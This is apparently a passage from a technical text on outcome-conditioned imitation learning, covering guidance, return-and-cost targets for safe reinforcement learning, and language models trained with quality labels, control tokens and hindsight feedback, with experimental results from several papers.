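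This is the exponential tilt from Kumar and colleagues' derivation, applied at every step to a prediction for the current situation. If the agent makes a mistake and can no longer reach 100, the predicted probability of 100 should fall to nearly zero and the program will request a lower return. A predicted probability of zero stays at zero however large $\kappa$ is, but a larger $\kappa$ magnifies small errors in the predicted probabilities of high returns. The tilt also doesn't correct for luck. In the safe-payment example, if the tilt is strong enough, the program still requests 1 and the agent gambles.

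The training is ordinary prediction of the next token, so a designer can change $\kappa$ without retraining.

### Guidance

Another way to ask for a higher score is to keep the best label and strengthen its effect. This technique, called guidance, amplifies the difference between a model's predictions with the label "good" and its predictions without a label. Image generators already used guidance when *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2025) connected it to reinforcement learning.

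Their policy generates an action by starting from random noise and moving in small steps towards something that resembles a recorded action. One network learns the direction of each step, both with a label and without one:

1. The program takes a recorded state and action and labels the action 1 if it was good and 0 if it wasn't.
2. In 10% of cases, it replaces the label with a blank. The network therefore also learns to imitate the behaviour policy as a whole.
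3. It mixes the action with random noise in a random proportion. The network learns to predict the direction from the noise to the action.

To choose an action, the program starts from noise and asks the network for two directions, $v_\varnothing$ with the blank label and $v_1$ with the label 1. It then takes a small step in the direction

$$v = v_\varnothing + w\,(v_1 - v_\varnothing)$$

and repeats this until it reaches a finished action. With $w = 0$, the agent imitates the behaviour policy. With $w = 1$, it follows an ordinary request for good behaviour. Above 1, each step goes further in the direction that distinguishes good actions from typical ones.

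In terms of probabilities, the policy that guidance aims for is

$$\pi_w(a \mid s) \propto \beta(a \mid s)\,P(\text{good} \mid s,a)^w,$$

where $\beta$ is the behaviour policy. If "good" means success in the three-action example, an exponent of 1 gives the usual 46%. An exponent of 2 multiplies each action's original probability by the square of its success rate, which gives 69%. That is exactly the policy that a second round of training produced, and an exponent of 3 gives the 77% of a third round. Fractional values are possible too, with 1.5 giving 60%.

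In theory, guidance therefore achieves for a single decision what further rounds would, without new attempts. The two differ in tasks with many steps, because further rounds also update the estimate of how well each first action works once later actions have improved, while guidance keeps using success rates from the original behaviour policy.

New attempts also correct mistakes, which guidance can't do. Suppose the behaviour policy took a fourth action once in 1,000 attempts and it happened to succeed, so its success rate in the log is 100% although its true rate is 5%. The agent takes this action about 1% of the time with an exponent of 2, 9% with an exponent of 10, and 99% with an exponent of 40, at which point the agent's actual success rate drops to 6%. If the agent collected new attempts instead, the action would usually fail and its probability would soon drop.

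*ReGuide* (2026) combines guidance with repetition for robot policies. A second network learns from the robot's successful and failed attempts to predict how a situation will develop, and *ReGuide* uses these predictions to guide the robot's actions. It then updates the policy itself on the new data and repeats the process.

Frans and colleagues prove that the guided policy is at least as good as the behaviour policy for any $w \ge 0$, provided that the label's probability never falls as the action's advantage rises. The proof assumes exact advantages and an exact policy, and it doesn't show that a larger $w$ is always better. If the label's probability grows exponentially with the advantage, the guided policy is also the solution to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, with $w = 1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the temperature. Weighted regression requires training a new network for each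 temperature, whereas guidance can use the same network for all of them.

In their main experiments with rewards, Frans and colleagues used a simpler label, marking an action as good whenever its estimated advantage was zero or more. In theory, the strength of guidance then shouldn't matter, because each action's probability of being good is either 0 or 1, and raising 0 or 1 to a positive power doesn't change it. In the three-action example, the second and third actions both have positive advantages. The ideal policy takes the second 75% of the time and the third 25%, for a success rate of 35% at any positive $w$.

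Yet Frans and colleagues acknowledge that changing $w$ did improve performance in practice. This may be because the network forms each action gradually from noise. While an action is still half noise, it could turn out either good or bad, and a larger $w$ pushes it further from the boundary between good and bad. The combined direction also matches the formula exactly only for a finished action, so the guided policy may differ from the one the formula describes.

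Frans and colleagues report that, on offline benchmarks, guidance consistently beat standard ways of turning a value function into a policy, including advantage-weighted regression. Performance rose with $w$ up to a point and then fell, which fits the example of the fourth action. The value function in these experiments still had to be learned by a separate method, with the usual risks of value learning.

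Guidance needs no value function when the label is a goal. A user can't ask for more than reaching a location, but guidance can favour actions more likely to lead there. Frans and colleagues compared a model's behaviour for a given goal with its behaviour without one, and amplified the difference. This beat ordinary goal-conditioned cloning on tasks with numerical states and with images, and sometimes doubled the success rate. Eysenbach and colleagues' correction for repeated relabelling uses a similar ratio between goal-directed and average behaviour.

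### Joint targets for return and safety

Many tasks have a safety limit as well as a reward. A running robot might incur a cost for each time step above a speed limit, with a maximum total cost per episode. Constrained Decision Transformer gives the network two targets, one for the return and one for the cost, and counts both down as the episode proceeds.

However, the user wants the highest possible return but will accept any cost below the limit. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that training ignores this difference and teaches the model to match both targets. The pair of targets also has to be realistic, because a log may contain many fast episodes and many safe ones but almost none that are both.

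Bai and colleagues extend Brandfonbrener and colleagues' bound on the shortfall to pairs of targets, a requested return and a requested cost. The bound keeps the same form, up to a constant factor, but coverage is now the probability that the behaviour policy obtains both in the same episode. If 10% of episodes have the requested return, but only 1% of those also have the requested cost, coverage falls from 0.1 to 0.001 and the bound becomes about 84 times as large.

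The result for costs, as Bai and colleagues state it, limits only how far the actual cost can fall below the target. A safety guarantee needs a limit on how far the cost can rise above the target. The same argument should provide that limit when costs are bounded, but the limit would still be weak for rare combinations.

Their own method, RCDT, changes the training instead of the request. It gives more weight to episodes with high returns and low costs, rewards actions that a learned value function rates highly, and penalizes actions with a high predicted cost. During training, the penalty grows when the predicted cost is above a reference level and shrinks when it is below. For an ideal model, the episode weights would make no difference at the first step, because all episodes with the same pair of labels have the same weight. They may still help a real network by focusing its limited capacity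 on useful requests. Bai and colleagues report better combinations of return and cost than earlier methods, with one trained model serving several cost limits. But the value and cost predictions reintroduce bootstrapping, and the penalty doesn't guarantee that a particular request is safe.

Wachi and colleagues leave the trained model as it is and measure how it responds to different targets. Under assumptions that include a nearly deterministic world and some coverage of the requested pair, they show that the gap between target and result is approximately

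$$J(\pi_z) - z \approx \frac{H^2}{\sqrt{n}}\,\mathcal{F}(z) + \text{a small bias}.$$

Here $z$ is the pair of targets, $J(\pi_z)$ is the average return and cost that result, $n$ is the number of recorded episodes and $H$ is the number of steps in each. The random function $\mathcal{F}$ is a Gaussian process, which is smooth under suitable conditions, so similar targets have similar gaps. A few measurements can therefore show how the model will respond to targets that nobody has tried yet. Their method, called PLS, works as follows:

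1. The user supplies one pair of targets that is known to be safe, for example with a very low return and cost.
2. The program runs the policy with those targets and records the return and cost.
3. It fits one statistical model to the returns and another to the costs. Each gives an estimate and a margin of uncertainty for every other pair.
4. It tries new pairs only if the cost would be within the limit even on a pessimistic estimate. Among these, it prefers uncertain pairs that could show further targets to be safe.
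5. Once the remaining uncertainty is small, it looks for the pair with the highest return among those it considers safe.

Wachi and colleagues prove that, with a probability the user chooses in advance, every pair the program tries keeps the average cost within the limit. After enough trials, the program also finds a pair whose return is close to that of the best safe pair. The guarantee concerns average cost, so single episodes can still exceed the limit. It also requires accurate statistical models and a known bound on how quickly the cost can change between neighbouring targets. Wachi and colleagues warn that a few unsafe trials may occur in practice.

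The experiments compared PLS with Constrained Decision Transformer using the same network settings. The only important difference was the choice of targets. Constrained Decision Transformer used the highest return in the data and the cost limit itself as its targets. The table shows results for four of the nine simulated tasks, averaged over five runs. A return of 1 matches the best episode in the data, and a cost above 1 breaks the limit.

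| Task | Fixed targets: return | Fixed targets: cost | PLS: return | PLS: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant-Circle | 0.47 | 2.23 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Drone-Circle | 0.60 | 1.12 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| Ant-Run | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Hopper-Velocity | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.83 | 0.42 |

With fixed targets, the model broke the limit on the first two tasks, while PLS stayed within it on all nine. On Hopper-Velocity, the fixed targets kept the cost lower than necessary, and PLS got a higher return by using more of the allowed cost. On the other five tasks, the two methods' returns differed by at most 0.03. PLS has an advantage over purely offline methods because it can try out targets in the environment, but it adjusts only two numbers and so needs far fewer trials than learning a whole policy. Adjusting only two numbers also limits what PLS can achieve because, as Wachi and colleagues note, the best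 targets for a trained model do not necessarily give the best policy for the task.

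## Language models trained on quality labels

Outcome-conditioned imitation needs little adaptation for language models. The prompt is the state, the response is the action, and the label is the score an evaluator gave the response. A developer can write the score into the prompt as a number or use a control token, a special token that comes before a piece of text and marks the quality or kind of the text. Language models already learn to predict each token from the ones before it, so the loss stays the same and only the training text changes.

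Luck is a smaller problem for text than for games or driving. Every word the model writes appears in the text, and a classifier always gives the same text the same score, so $\varepsilon$ is zero in Brandfonbrener and colleagues' bound on the shortfall. An ideal model asked for "good" would always write something the classifier labels good, as long as the data contain good continuations of the prompt. Luck still matters when human raters disagree about the same text, or when the score depends on how another person replies. Most of the remaining difficulty comes from the evaluator, because the model learns to produce whatever the evaluator scored highly, including text it scored highly by mistake.

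### Control codes

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained a language model with 1.63 billion parameters on 140 gigabytes of text, and started every training sequence with a code for its source. The codes stood for Wikipedia, books, product reviews, individual Reddit forums and so on. The model learns the probability of a text $x$ given its code $c$, one token at a time:

$$P(x \mid c) = \prod_i P(x_i \mid x_{<i}, c).$$

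The model continued the opening words "A knife" as a horror story under one code and as a product review under another. A further code set the star rating of a review. This is close to a quality label, but the stars rate the product rather than the writing, so a request for five stars should produce an enthusiastic review, not necessarily a well-written one.

### A tag for every sentence

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, labelled text by its judged quality rather than its source. They did this during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of ordinary text. In their method, called conditional training, each sentence or line of code is preceded by a "good" or "bad" control token, depending on whether an automatic evaluator's score passed a threshold. Tagging each sentence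 worked much better than tagging whole documents. With sentence-level tags, a long document containing one insult still provides many good examples.

They tested the method on three kinds of unwanted text:

| Unwanted text | Evaluator | Condition for a "good" tag |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | Detoxify, a classifier that estimates the probability that text is toxic | Probability of at most about 0.06% |
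| Personal information | Scrubadub, a program that looks for names, email addresses, phone numbers and similar details | Nothing detected |
| Python code that breaks the PEP8 style guide | pycodestyle, a program that checks the rules | No violations |

Korbak and colleagues trained small models, with 124 million parameters, from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens. They started each generated sample with the "good" token. For the first two tasks, they also blocked the models from generating either the "good" or the "bad" token, so each sample's only label was the one at the start. They left 1% of sentences untagged in training, which slightly improved the models' general ability.

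"Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences" compares conditional training with ordinary pretraining and four other ways of using the same scores. Filtering drops every document whose average score is too low and repeats the remaining ones until the model has seen as many tokens as under the other methods. Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of each token in a bad segment by maximizing $\log(1 - \pi(x_i \mid x_{<i}))$ instead of $\log \pi(x_i \mid x_{<i})$. The other two are reward-weighted regression and advantage-weighted regression.

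Korbak and colleagues used two main measures. The misalignment score is the evaluator's average score for 4,096 samples the model wrote without a prompt, and lower is better. To measure lost capability, they estimated the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{GPT-3}} \,\|\, \pi)$, which is small if the model gives high probability to text written by GPT-3, a far larger model. For code, they used a version of Codex instead of GPT-3. The KL measure favours ordinary pretraining because GPT-3 was trained that way, and they acknowledge that a model can move away from GPT-3 without getting worse at anything useful.

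Ordinary pretraining scored 0.0141 on offensive language, and conditional training scored 0.0011, about thirteen times lower. Conditional training was the only method with one of the best available trade-offs between the two measures on all three tasks.

| Method | What it does with bad text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional training | Learns it under the "bad" token | Lowest misalignment on two tasks, second on code style |
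| Filtering | Deletes the document | Lowest misalignment on code style, but the largest capability loss on personal information and code |
| Unlikelihood training | Lowers its probability | Large improvement on offensive language, small on the other two |
| Reward- and advantage-weighted regression | Gives it less weight | Slight improvement, with a significant capability loss |

The settings may partly explain the poor result for reward-weighted regression. For offensive language, the reward was minus the probability of toxicity and the temperature was 1, so the most toxic sentence possible still had $e^{-1}$, or 37%, of the weight of a harmless one. A lower temperature would have reduced the weight of toxic text further, but would also have made less use of the data. Conditional training avoids this tradeoff because the model can learn from toxic text at full weight and still distinguish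 it from other text.

On standard tests of language ability, conditional training roughly matched ordinary pretraining. It was slightly better at predicting the last word of a passage, and after further training on text classification it came closer to ordinary pretraining than the other four methods did. Its samples were a little less varied. But on programming problems, the methods that used the scores did worse than ordinary pretraining, and only filtering caught up when the model had 100 tries at each problem.

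Korbak and colleagues also had another language model write prompts to provoke unwanted text over ten rounds, building on the most successful prompts so far. On offensive language and personal information, models trained with conditional training still scored up to ten times lower than ordinarily pretrained models after the last round. But scores rose from round to round for every method, with no sign of levelling off.

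Some prompts also produced worse results than the averages. The most effective prompt against the ordinary model drew replies with an average toxicity of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for the conditional model. The conditional model did worse on personal information. A prompt that listed five email addresses drew 0.058 detected items per character from it, while the worst prompt for the ordinary model drew 0.036. The "good" token came before the prompt, so the conditional model had to continue text in which email addresses immediately followed a "good" label. The tagging rule should have kept that combination out of its training data.

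### Labels from the start or only at the end

Developers normally pretrain a model on unlabelled text and deal with unwanted behaviour later, in fine-tuning. Korbak and colleagues tested this approach by taking models that had completed 50% or 90% of ordinary pretraining and using quality labels only for the rest. On personal information, conditional training from the start gave a misalignment score of 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 when labels were used for the last half and 0.0023 when they were used for the last tenth. The paper describes using labels from the start as two to three times more effective than fine-tuning on the last tenth, but these figures give a ratio of about 1.8. Labels throughout pretraining also did better on the other two tasks and made the model more resistant to hostile prompts. On personal information, it took ten rounds of these prompts to reach the score that a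 fine-tuned model reached after one.

Part of the gap may come from introducing the label tokens late. Both alignment and general ability dropped noticeably for the first 100 million tokens after the labels appeared, about a third of the shorter fine-tuning run. But even that run was longer than usual, since fine-tuning usually takes less than 2% of the training budget. The experiment doesn't compare labels with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Korbak and colleagues tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty but left it out because their results were not competitive with supervised fine-tuning.

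### Why labelled bad text can be better than none

If a designer wants only good text, deleting the bad text seems simpler than labelling it. One argument for labels starts from how a model uses its context. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, write an ordinary model's prediction as a mixture over the kinds of text $k$ that it might be reading. With $h$ for the text so far and $w$ for the next word, the mixture is

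$$P(w \mid h) = \sum_k P(k \mid h)\,P(w \mid h, k).$$

Suppose there are two kinds of text, hostile and civil, and the next sentence is an insult 50% of the time in hostile text and 1% of the time in civil text. After a polite opening, the model assigns a 2% probability to the text being hostile, so the chance of an insult is about 2%. After a rude opening, that probability is 70%, and the chance of an insult rises to about 35%. Whoever writes the prompt therefore controls the factor $P(k \mid h)$. Labelling the text "civil" removes that factor from the sum, so the chance of an insult is 1% after either opening.

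Deleting hostile documents from the training data is another way to make a model write civil text. But a model trained on almost no rude sentences has little basis for continuing a prompt that contains one. If each sentence is tagged for quality instead, the training data keeps many rude sentences, some of them followed by a civil sentence tagged "good", which is the kind of continuation the user wants.

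Deleting bad text also discards the useful information in it. A rude forum post about engine repair still contains information about engines, and it is as useful as other text for learning grammar. The same reasoning supported using return labels instead of filtering on Atari.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, give some evidence that filtering out too much harmful text can make a model less safe. They scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters. After instruction training that included refusing harmful requests, and then fine-tuning on mathematics problems, the model pretrained on unfiltered text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, while the one pretrained only on text scored 0 complied with 43.8%. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it.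 Filtering did much better in Korbak and colleagues' experiments, but they mostly measured what a model writes unprompted, where it helps not to have seen bad text.

Quality labels are unsuitable when the aim is for a model not to know something, because the model still learns the material and can produce it under the other label. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead removed medical text from the training data, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Filtering single tokens harmed other abilities less than filtering whole documents, and it became more effective with scale. For their largest models, it slowed learning about medicine 7,000-fold, measured in compute. *Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities* (2026) analyses statistically when quality labels make a model's estimates improve at a faster rate as data accumulate, and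 when they bring only a constant gain.

### Quark and repeated sampling

A fixed collection of text limits what a label can ask for, as a fixed log does for a robot. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, therefore applied the cycle of acting, labelling and retraining to a language model that had already finished pretraining:

1. The model writes continuations of a set of prompts, and an evaluator scores them.
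2. The program adds them to a pool of all the samples so far, sorts the pool by score and divides it into equal groups, usually five. Each group has its own reward token.
3. The model trains on all the groups, with the reward token in front of the prompt. A KL penalty keeps it close to the original model.
4. The model writes new continuations under the token for the best group, and the cycle repeats.

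The labels are relative, so nobody has to choose a number. As the samples improve, older ones fall into lower groups, and the best token comes to represent better text. In the three-action example, early attempts slowed improvement when two rounds of data were pooled, and relative labels should reduce this effect. The reward token is a learned vector. Lu and colleagues relate it to prompt and prefix tuning, which adapt a model to a task by learning a few vectors to put before the input. Those methods can leave the model's own weights unchanged, whereas Quark trains both the weights and the token vectors.

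They started from a version of GPT-2, used a commercial toxicity detector as the evaluator, and compared their method with PPO, then the standard algorithm for reinforcement learning from human feedback. For each prompt, the models wrote 25 continuations. The first two rows below give the probability that at least one of them was toxic. The last row gives perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under a larger model, so lower values usually mean more fluent writing.

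| Measure | GPT-2 | PPO | Quark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, prompts like those in training | 0.520 | 0.044 | 0.035 |
| Toxicity, story-writing prompts | 0.610 | 0.048 | 0.018 |
| Perplexity, prompts like those in training | 11.31 | 14.27 | 12.47 |

Quark did better than PPO on all three measures, with fewer parameters and less training time. Human judges saw a smaller difference. On the first set of prompts, they judged each model's text less toxic in 12% of comparisons, although they more often found Quark's fluent and on topic. On the story prompts, they judged Quark's text less toxic in 15% of comparisons and PPO's in 8%. Lu and colleagues also tested sentiment, using prompts from which GPT-2 essentially never produced a positive continuation. Quark produced one 47% of the time and PPO 43%, so what the models learned from other prompts carried over to these.

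Changes to the method show what each part contributes:

| Who writes the new samples | Groups used in training | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current model, with the best token | All | 0.035 | 12.72 |
| The current model, with the best token | Best only | 0.014 | 21.92 |
| The original model | All | 0.183 | 12.53 |
| The current model, without tokens | Best only | 0.146 | 14.19 |

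Training only on samples from the original model reduced toxicity from about 0.52 to 0.183, and using fresh samples from the improving model reduced it further, to 0.035. Training only on the best-scored group made the text less toxic but also less fluent and much more repetitive, with the share of distinct word pairs falling from 0.79 to 0.43. Lu and colleagues suspect overfitting to a small set of examples. In this case, including the poorly scored text helped preserve the model's general writing ability.

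In theory, the second and fourth rows should give similar results, because a token that is the same in every example carries no information and both rows are then filtered cloning. Their results are hard to reconcile, so something else in the training must differ, and small differences in this table deserve caution.

### A requested score on an 8-billion-parameter model

In *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Hu, Tao and colleagues at NVIDIA tested the idea on a larger model and on general helpfulness. They trained a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer, and used it to score about 100,000 existing answers. In conditional alignment, they wrote the score in the training text as an ordinary number just before the answer. They compared this method with filtering, reward-weighted regression and PPO. GPT-4 graded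 the answers to 160 questions from 1 to 10.

| Method | Average grade | Hours on an A100 processor |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, no scores | 6.45 | not given |
| Filtering | 6.05 | 27.5 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 5.62 | 64 |
| Conditional alignment | 7.06 | 65 |
| PPO | 7.02 | 730 |

Conditional alignment and PPO were effectively tied, with each doing better on one of the two sets of questions. Human judges also rated them about equal, based on how rich, clear and friendly the answers were, but didn't check whether the answers were true. Conditional alignment used much less computation, although Hu and colleagues had not fully optimized their PPO system.

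Hu and colleagues asked the model for answers scoring 5.0, although most of the training answers scored between −2.5 and 2.5. This extrapolation seems to have worked. In one example, given a question about how to manage time, the model produced a list of sensible suggestions when asked for a score of 5.0, a question of its own at 0.0, and a garbled instruction to write a program about differential equations at −5.0. Asking for a low score apparently led to irrelevant answers more than subtly bad ones. Hu and colleagues concede that their method does not address requests that fall outside the data.

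### Several scores at once

A single score merges qualities that users may want to set separately. SteerLM, which Dong and colleagues introduced in 2023, gives each answer several labels, such as quality, helpfulness and humour. *HelpSteer* (2023) applied this method to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, an open model from Meta. A smaller model first learned from human ratings to predict nine attributes. It then rated the training answers on each attribute from 0 to 4, and the large model learned to write answers given those ratings. An optional last step samples answers from the trained model and fine-tunes it on them once, whereas Quark repeats this cycle.

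*HelpSteer2* (2024) points out that nothing in the original method makes the answers actually have the requested values. Ordinary imitation would do so for an ideal model, but real networks respond imperfectly to their labels. SteerLM 2.0 adds a correction based on Bayes' rule. For a prompt $x$, an answer $y$ and attributes $a$, the ideal distribution is

$$P(y \mid a, x) \propto P(y \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, y),$$

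where the last factor comes from the model that predicts attributes. The program samples several answers from the SteerLM model and trains it to reduce its KL divergence from this target. An answer that doesn't fit the requested values thus loses probability even if the first round of training favoured it.

Direct comparisons with DPO (direct preference optimization) are scarce. DPO trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model or any sampling during training. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) tested both DPO and SteerLM on dialogue. DPO stayed fairly close to the starting model, while SteerLM moved far from it and reached a very large perplexity. However, the SteerLM result comes from a reimplementation in a paper that proposes a competing method based on written feedback. The original SteerLM trains mainly on answers from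 existing datasets instead of samples from the starting model, so its results may differ.

### The source as a label

*OpenChat* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) avoided the cost of scoring every answer by using the answer's source as its label. The training data were about 70,000 user-shared conversations, about 6,000 from GPT-4 and the rest from the weaker GPT-3.5. The text that introduced each speaker included the name of the source model. After training, users always prompted the model with the GPT-4 label.

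Labelling answers by source marks a poor GPT-4 answer as good and an excellent GPT-3.5 answer as bad. But luck can't improve an answer's label, because the label reflects the average quality of all answers from that source. ESPER's averaged labels work in a similar way.

Wang and colleagues derive their method from reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The reward $r_c$ is 1 for GPT-4 conversations and a smaller constant for the others, and the penalty is for moving away from $\pi_c$, the behaviour of source $c$. The solution is

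$$\pi^*(y \mid x, c) \propto \pi_c(y \mid x, c)\,\exp(r_c/\lambda),$$

with $\lambda$ again the temperature. In practice this is conditional training in which GPT-4 examples have a larger weight. But the reward depends only on the source, so within one source the exponential is a constant and cancels. As with RCDT's episode weights, the weighting would therefore change nothing for an ideal model, though it may help a real one.

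The resulting model, based on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, had an average win rate of 77.3% on three tests of instruction following. Meta's chat version of Llama 2 at the same size, trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, averaged 74.4%, and Vicuna 1.5, a supervised model with the same base, averaged 54.4%. However, GPT-4 judged at least two of the tests, and the model had learned to write like GPT-4. Wang and colleagues recognised this possible bias and repeated the evaluation with two other judges.

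### Tagged pretraining in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly focused on pretraining, with labels other than a plain "good" or "bad". *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) revived CTRL's idea by putting each document's web source before its text. Asking the model for text from English Wikipedia made its output significantly less toxic on the same kind of unprompted test that Korbak and colleagues had used. The same request also reduced toxicity in a model trained without source labels, but by less. This method doesn't require anyone to score the training text, but asking for Wikipedia text also makes the output read like an encyclopedia.

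Maini and colleagues put a warning tag at random places in harmful training text, amounting to 5% of its length, and never in safe text. The user doesn't request this label. Instead, the model learns to predict it, and those predictions are used to detect harmful text. While the model writes, the program keeps several candidate continuations, computes the probability that the next token in each would be the tag, and discards the half with the highest probabilities.

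Maini and colleagues also rewrote harmful text in an educational style and added examples of refusals and moral instruction. After fine-tuning on mathematics, models trained on this data complied with 20.0% of harmful requests, down from 38.8%. Adding the tags from the start of training reduced compliance to about 8%, while compliance was about 30% when the tag was introduced only in fine-tuning. This agrees with the 2023 result that labels work better from the start, and the model here was more than ten times as large. All the models had refused nearly all harmful requests before the mathematics training, so the benefit was that refusal survived further training better.

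Castillo and colleagues expand the two labels to 844, which describe the content and style of the next stretch of text. The labels come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down a language model's internal activity into often interpretable features. Each label can be on, off or unspecified. A separate encoder reads the labels and passes them to the part of the model that generates text, but the text cannot affect the encoder's output. The researchers also splice unrelated documents together in training, so that the earlier text is less useful for predicting what follows and the model has to rely on the labels.

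They report that their 3-billion-parameter model responds more strongly to steering than an earlier open model of similar size, and that it resists attempts to override the labels much better than open models steered through prompts or their internal activity. The attacks included learned vectors placed before the input, the technique behind learned control prompts. These labels describe a text, and the user decides what is good, so they would need an evaluator to serve as quality labels.

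Other projects improve pretraining data without tags. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) describes the 2023 work as an early success with control tokens. Its own method instead has a judge compare the model's continuations during pretraining, then trains the model on those comparisons with DPO. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) adds written reflections to selected documents and trains models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 500 billion tokens. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic documents that portray AI systems behaving well, and finds that also filtering out other discussion of AI brings little further benefit.

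Published training recipes give little sign that quality tags are standard in leading models. The clearest example of their use is PaLM 2, Google's main language model of 2023. Korbak and colleagues note that its developers got good results on toxicity by adding control tokens to only a fraction of the pretraining data. By contrast, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes its safety work as filtering the pretraining data, followed by supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation, which trains one model to imitate others. Castillo and colleagues likewise say that alignment in today's models happens in the last 1% of training tokens or later. Developers of the strongest models publish few details, so some may use tags without saying so.

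Quality labels have lost some of their appeal for fine-tuning. Their main advantage over PPO in 2023 was simplicity, and DPO, which trains on pairs of answers, now offers much of the same simplicity. RECAP, which trains robots on actions marked positive or negative, is a recent example of fine-tuning with labels outside text.

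## Language models trained on written feedback and relabelled instructions

A quality tag records how good an answer was but not what was good or bad about it. People usually give feedback in sentences, and a language model can condition on a sentence as easily as on a tag or a number.

Suppose a model works out 47 + 38 by adding 7 and 8 to get 15, writing down the 5, adding 4 and 3 to get 7, and answering 75. A teacher comments that the working is clear but the carried 1 is missing. Outcome-conditioned imitation puts this comment in the input and trains the model to output its original, incorrect working.

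| | Comment in the input | Question in the input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pair | Clear working, but you forgot to carry the 1, so the total is ten too low. | 47 + 38 | The working above, ending in 75 |
| Request at test time | Clear working, and you carried correctly. | 68 + 57 | If all goes well, working that ends in 125 |

The training data may not contain the exact comment in the second row. The model then has to interpret it by combining comments about clear working with comments about carrying, using what it learned about language in pretraining. The 2023 methods required much less of the model, because their comments amounted to "good" or "bad".

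### Chain of Hindsight

Chain of Hindsight places several answers to one prompt in a single sequence, each with a comment. For the sum, the sequence would be the question, then "Bad: 75", then "Good: 85". In *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback*, Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023) started from datasets in which people had chosen the better of two answers. They turned each choice into text with templates such as "A good summary" and "a worse summary", so nobody wrote critiques of individual answers.

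The model learns to predict the answers but not the comments:

$$L = -\sum_i m_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}),$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if token $x_i$ belongs to an answer and 0 if it belongs to a comment. (The formula covers every answer in the sequence, though the paper also describes averaging the loss over the last answer only.) The two answers are often similar, so a model could lower its loss by copying the earlier one. To discourage this, the program hides up to 5% of the earlier tokens at random. At test time, it puts the favourable comment after the prompt and the model writes the answer.

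Liu and colleagues fine-tuned open models such as the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J and hired 75 people to compare the results. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each side won. The rest were ties.

| Opponent | Summaries: Chain of Hindsight | Summaries: opponent | Dialogue: Chain of Hindsight | Dialogue: opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on preferred answers | 44.0 | 28.2 | 39.4 | 19.1 |
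| One label before one answer | 42.3 | 29.6 | 36.8 | 22.1 |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback, with PPO | 45.3 | 30.8 | 36.9 | 23.4 |

The middle row is ordinary conditional training, so the gap there suggests that putting a good and a bad answer side by side helps. The wording of the comments mattered less. When Liu and colleagues replaced the descriptive templates with bare "good" and "bad" labels, the judges saw no difference in 74% of comparisons, preferred the descriptive version in 15%, and preferred the bare one in 11%. The method did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning on the smallest models and overtook it only as model size increased.

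### An instruction that the wrong answer satisfies

Hindsight Experience Replay turned a robot's failed attempt into a successful example by changing the goal. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers*, do the same with instructions. When a model gives a wrong answer to the instruction "Generate a correct answer to this problem", they change the instruction to "Generate a wrong answer to this problem", which the answer satisfies. Their experiments used only these two instructions, so the label carries no more information than a token marking the answer as good or bad.

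The model samples answers, a script checks each final answer and swaps the instruction if necessary, and the model trains on the corrected pairs. The cycle then repeats. The loss has three parts:

$$L = L_{\text{imitation}} + \alpha L_{\text{contrast}} + \beta L_{\text{entropy}},$$

$$L_{\text{contrast}} = -\sum_i \log \frac{P(o_i \mid q_i, p_i)}{\sum_k P(o_i \mid q_k, p_k)}.$$

Here $o_i$ is an answer, $q_i$ its question and $p_i$ its relabelled instruction. The contrast term is low when each answer is much more probable under its own question and instruction than under the others in the batch, so it penalizes a model that ignores the instruction. The entropy term keeps the answers varied.

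Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 12 reasoning tasks from BigBench, a public collection, using FLAN-T5-large, a small language model. Averaging their results over the tasks gives these accuracies:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 26.8% |
| PPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer | 34.7% |
| Repeated filtered cloning of correct answers | 56.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the true answers | 64.1% |
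| Hindsight instruction relabelling | 67.7% |

More than half of the lead over filtered cloning comes from two tasks that require tracking five or seven objects as people swap them. The two methods performed about equally on several other tasks. An ideal model with two labels would do no better than filtered cloning, as in the three-action example, so the lead must come from how a real network learns. Training details also matter. Removing the entropy term reduced accuracy on one logic task from 91.7% to 48.3%, and removing label smoothing, which stops a network from becoming too certain of its targets, reduced it to 23.3%. The comparison with PPO is weak evidence against reinforcement learning, because PPO hardly improved on the untrained model in most tasks even after Zhang and colleagues tuned it.

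### Conditioning on real critiques

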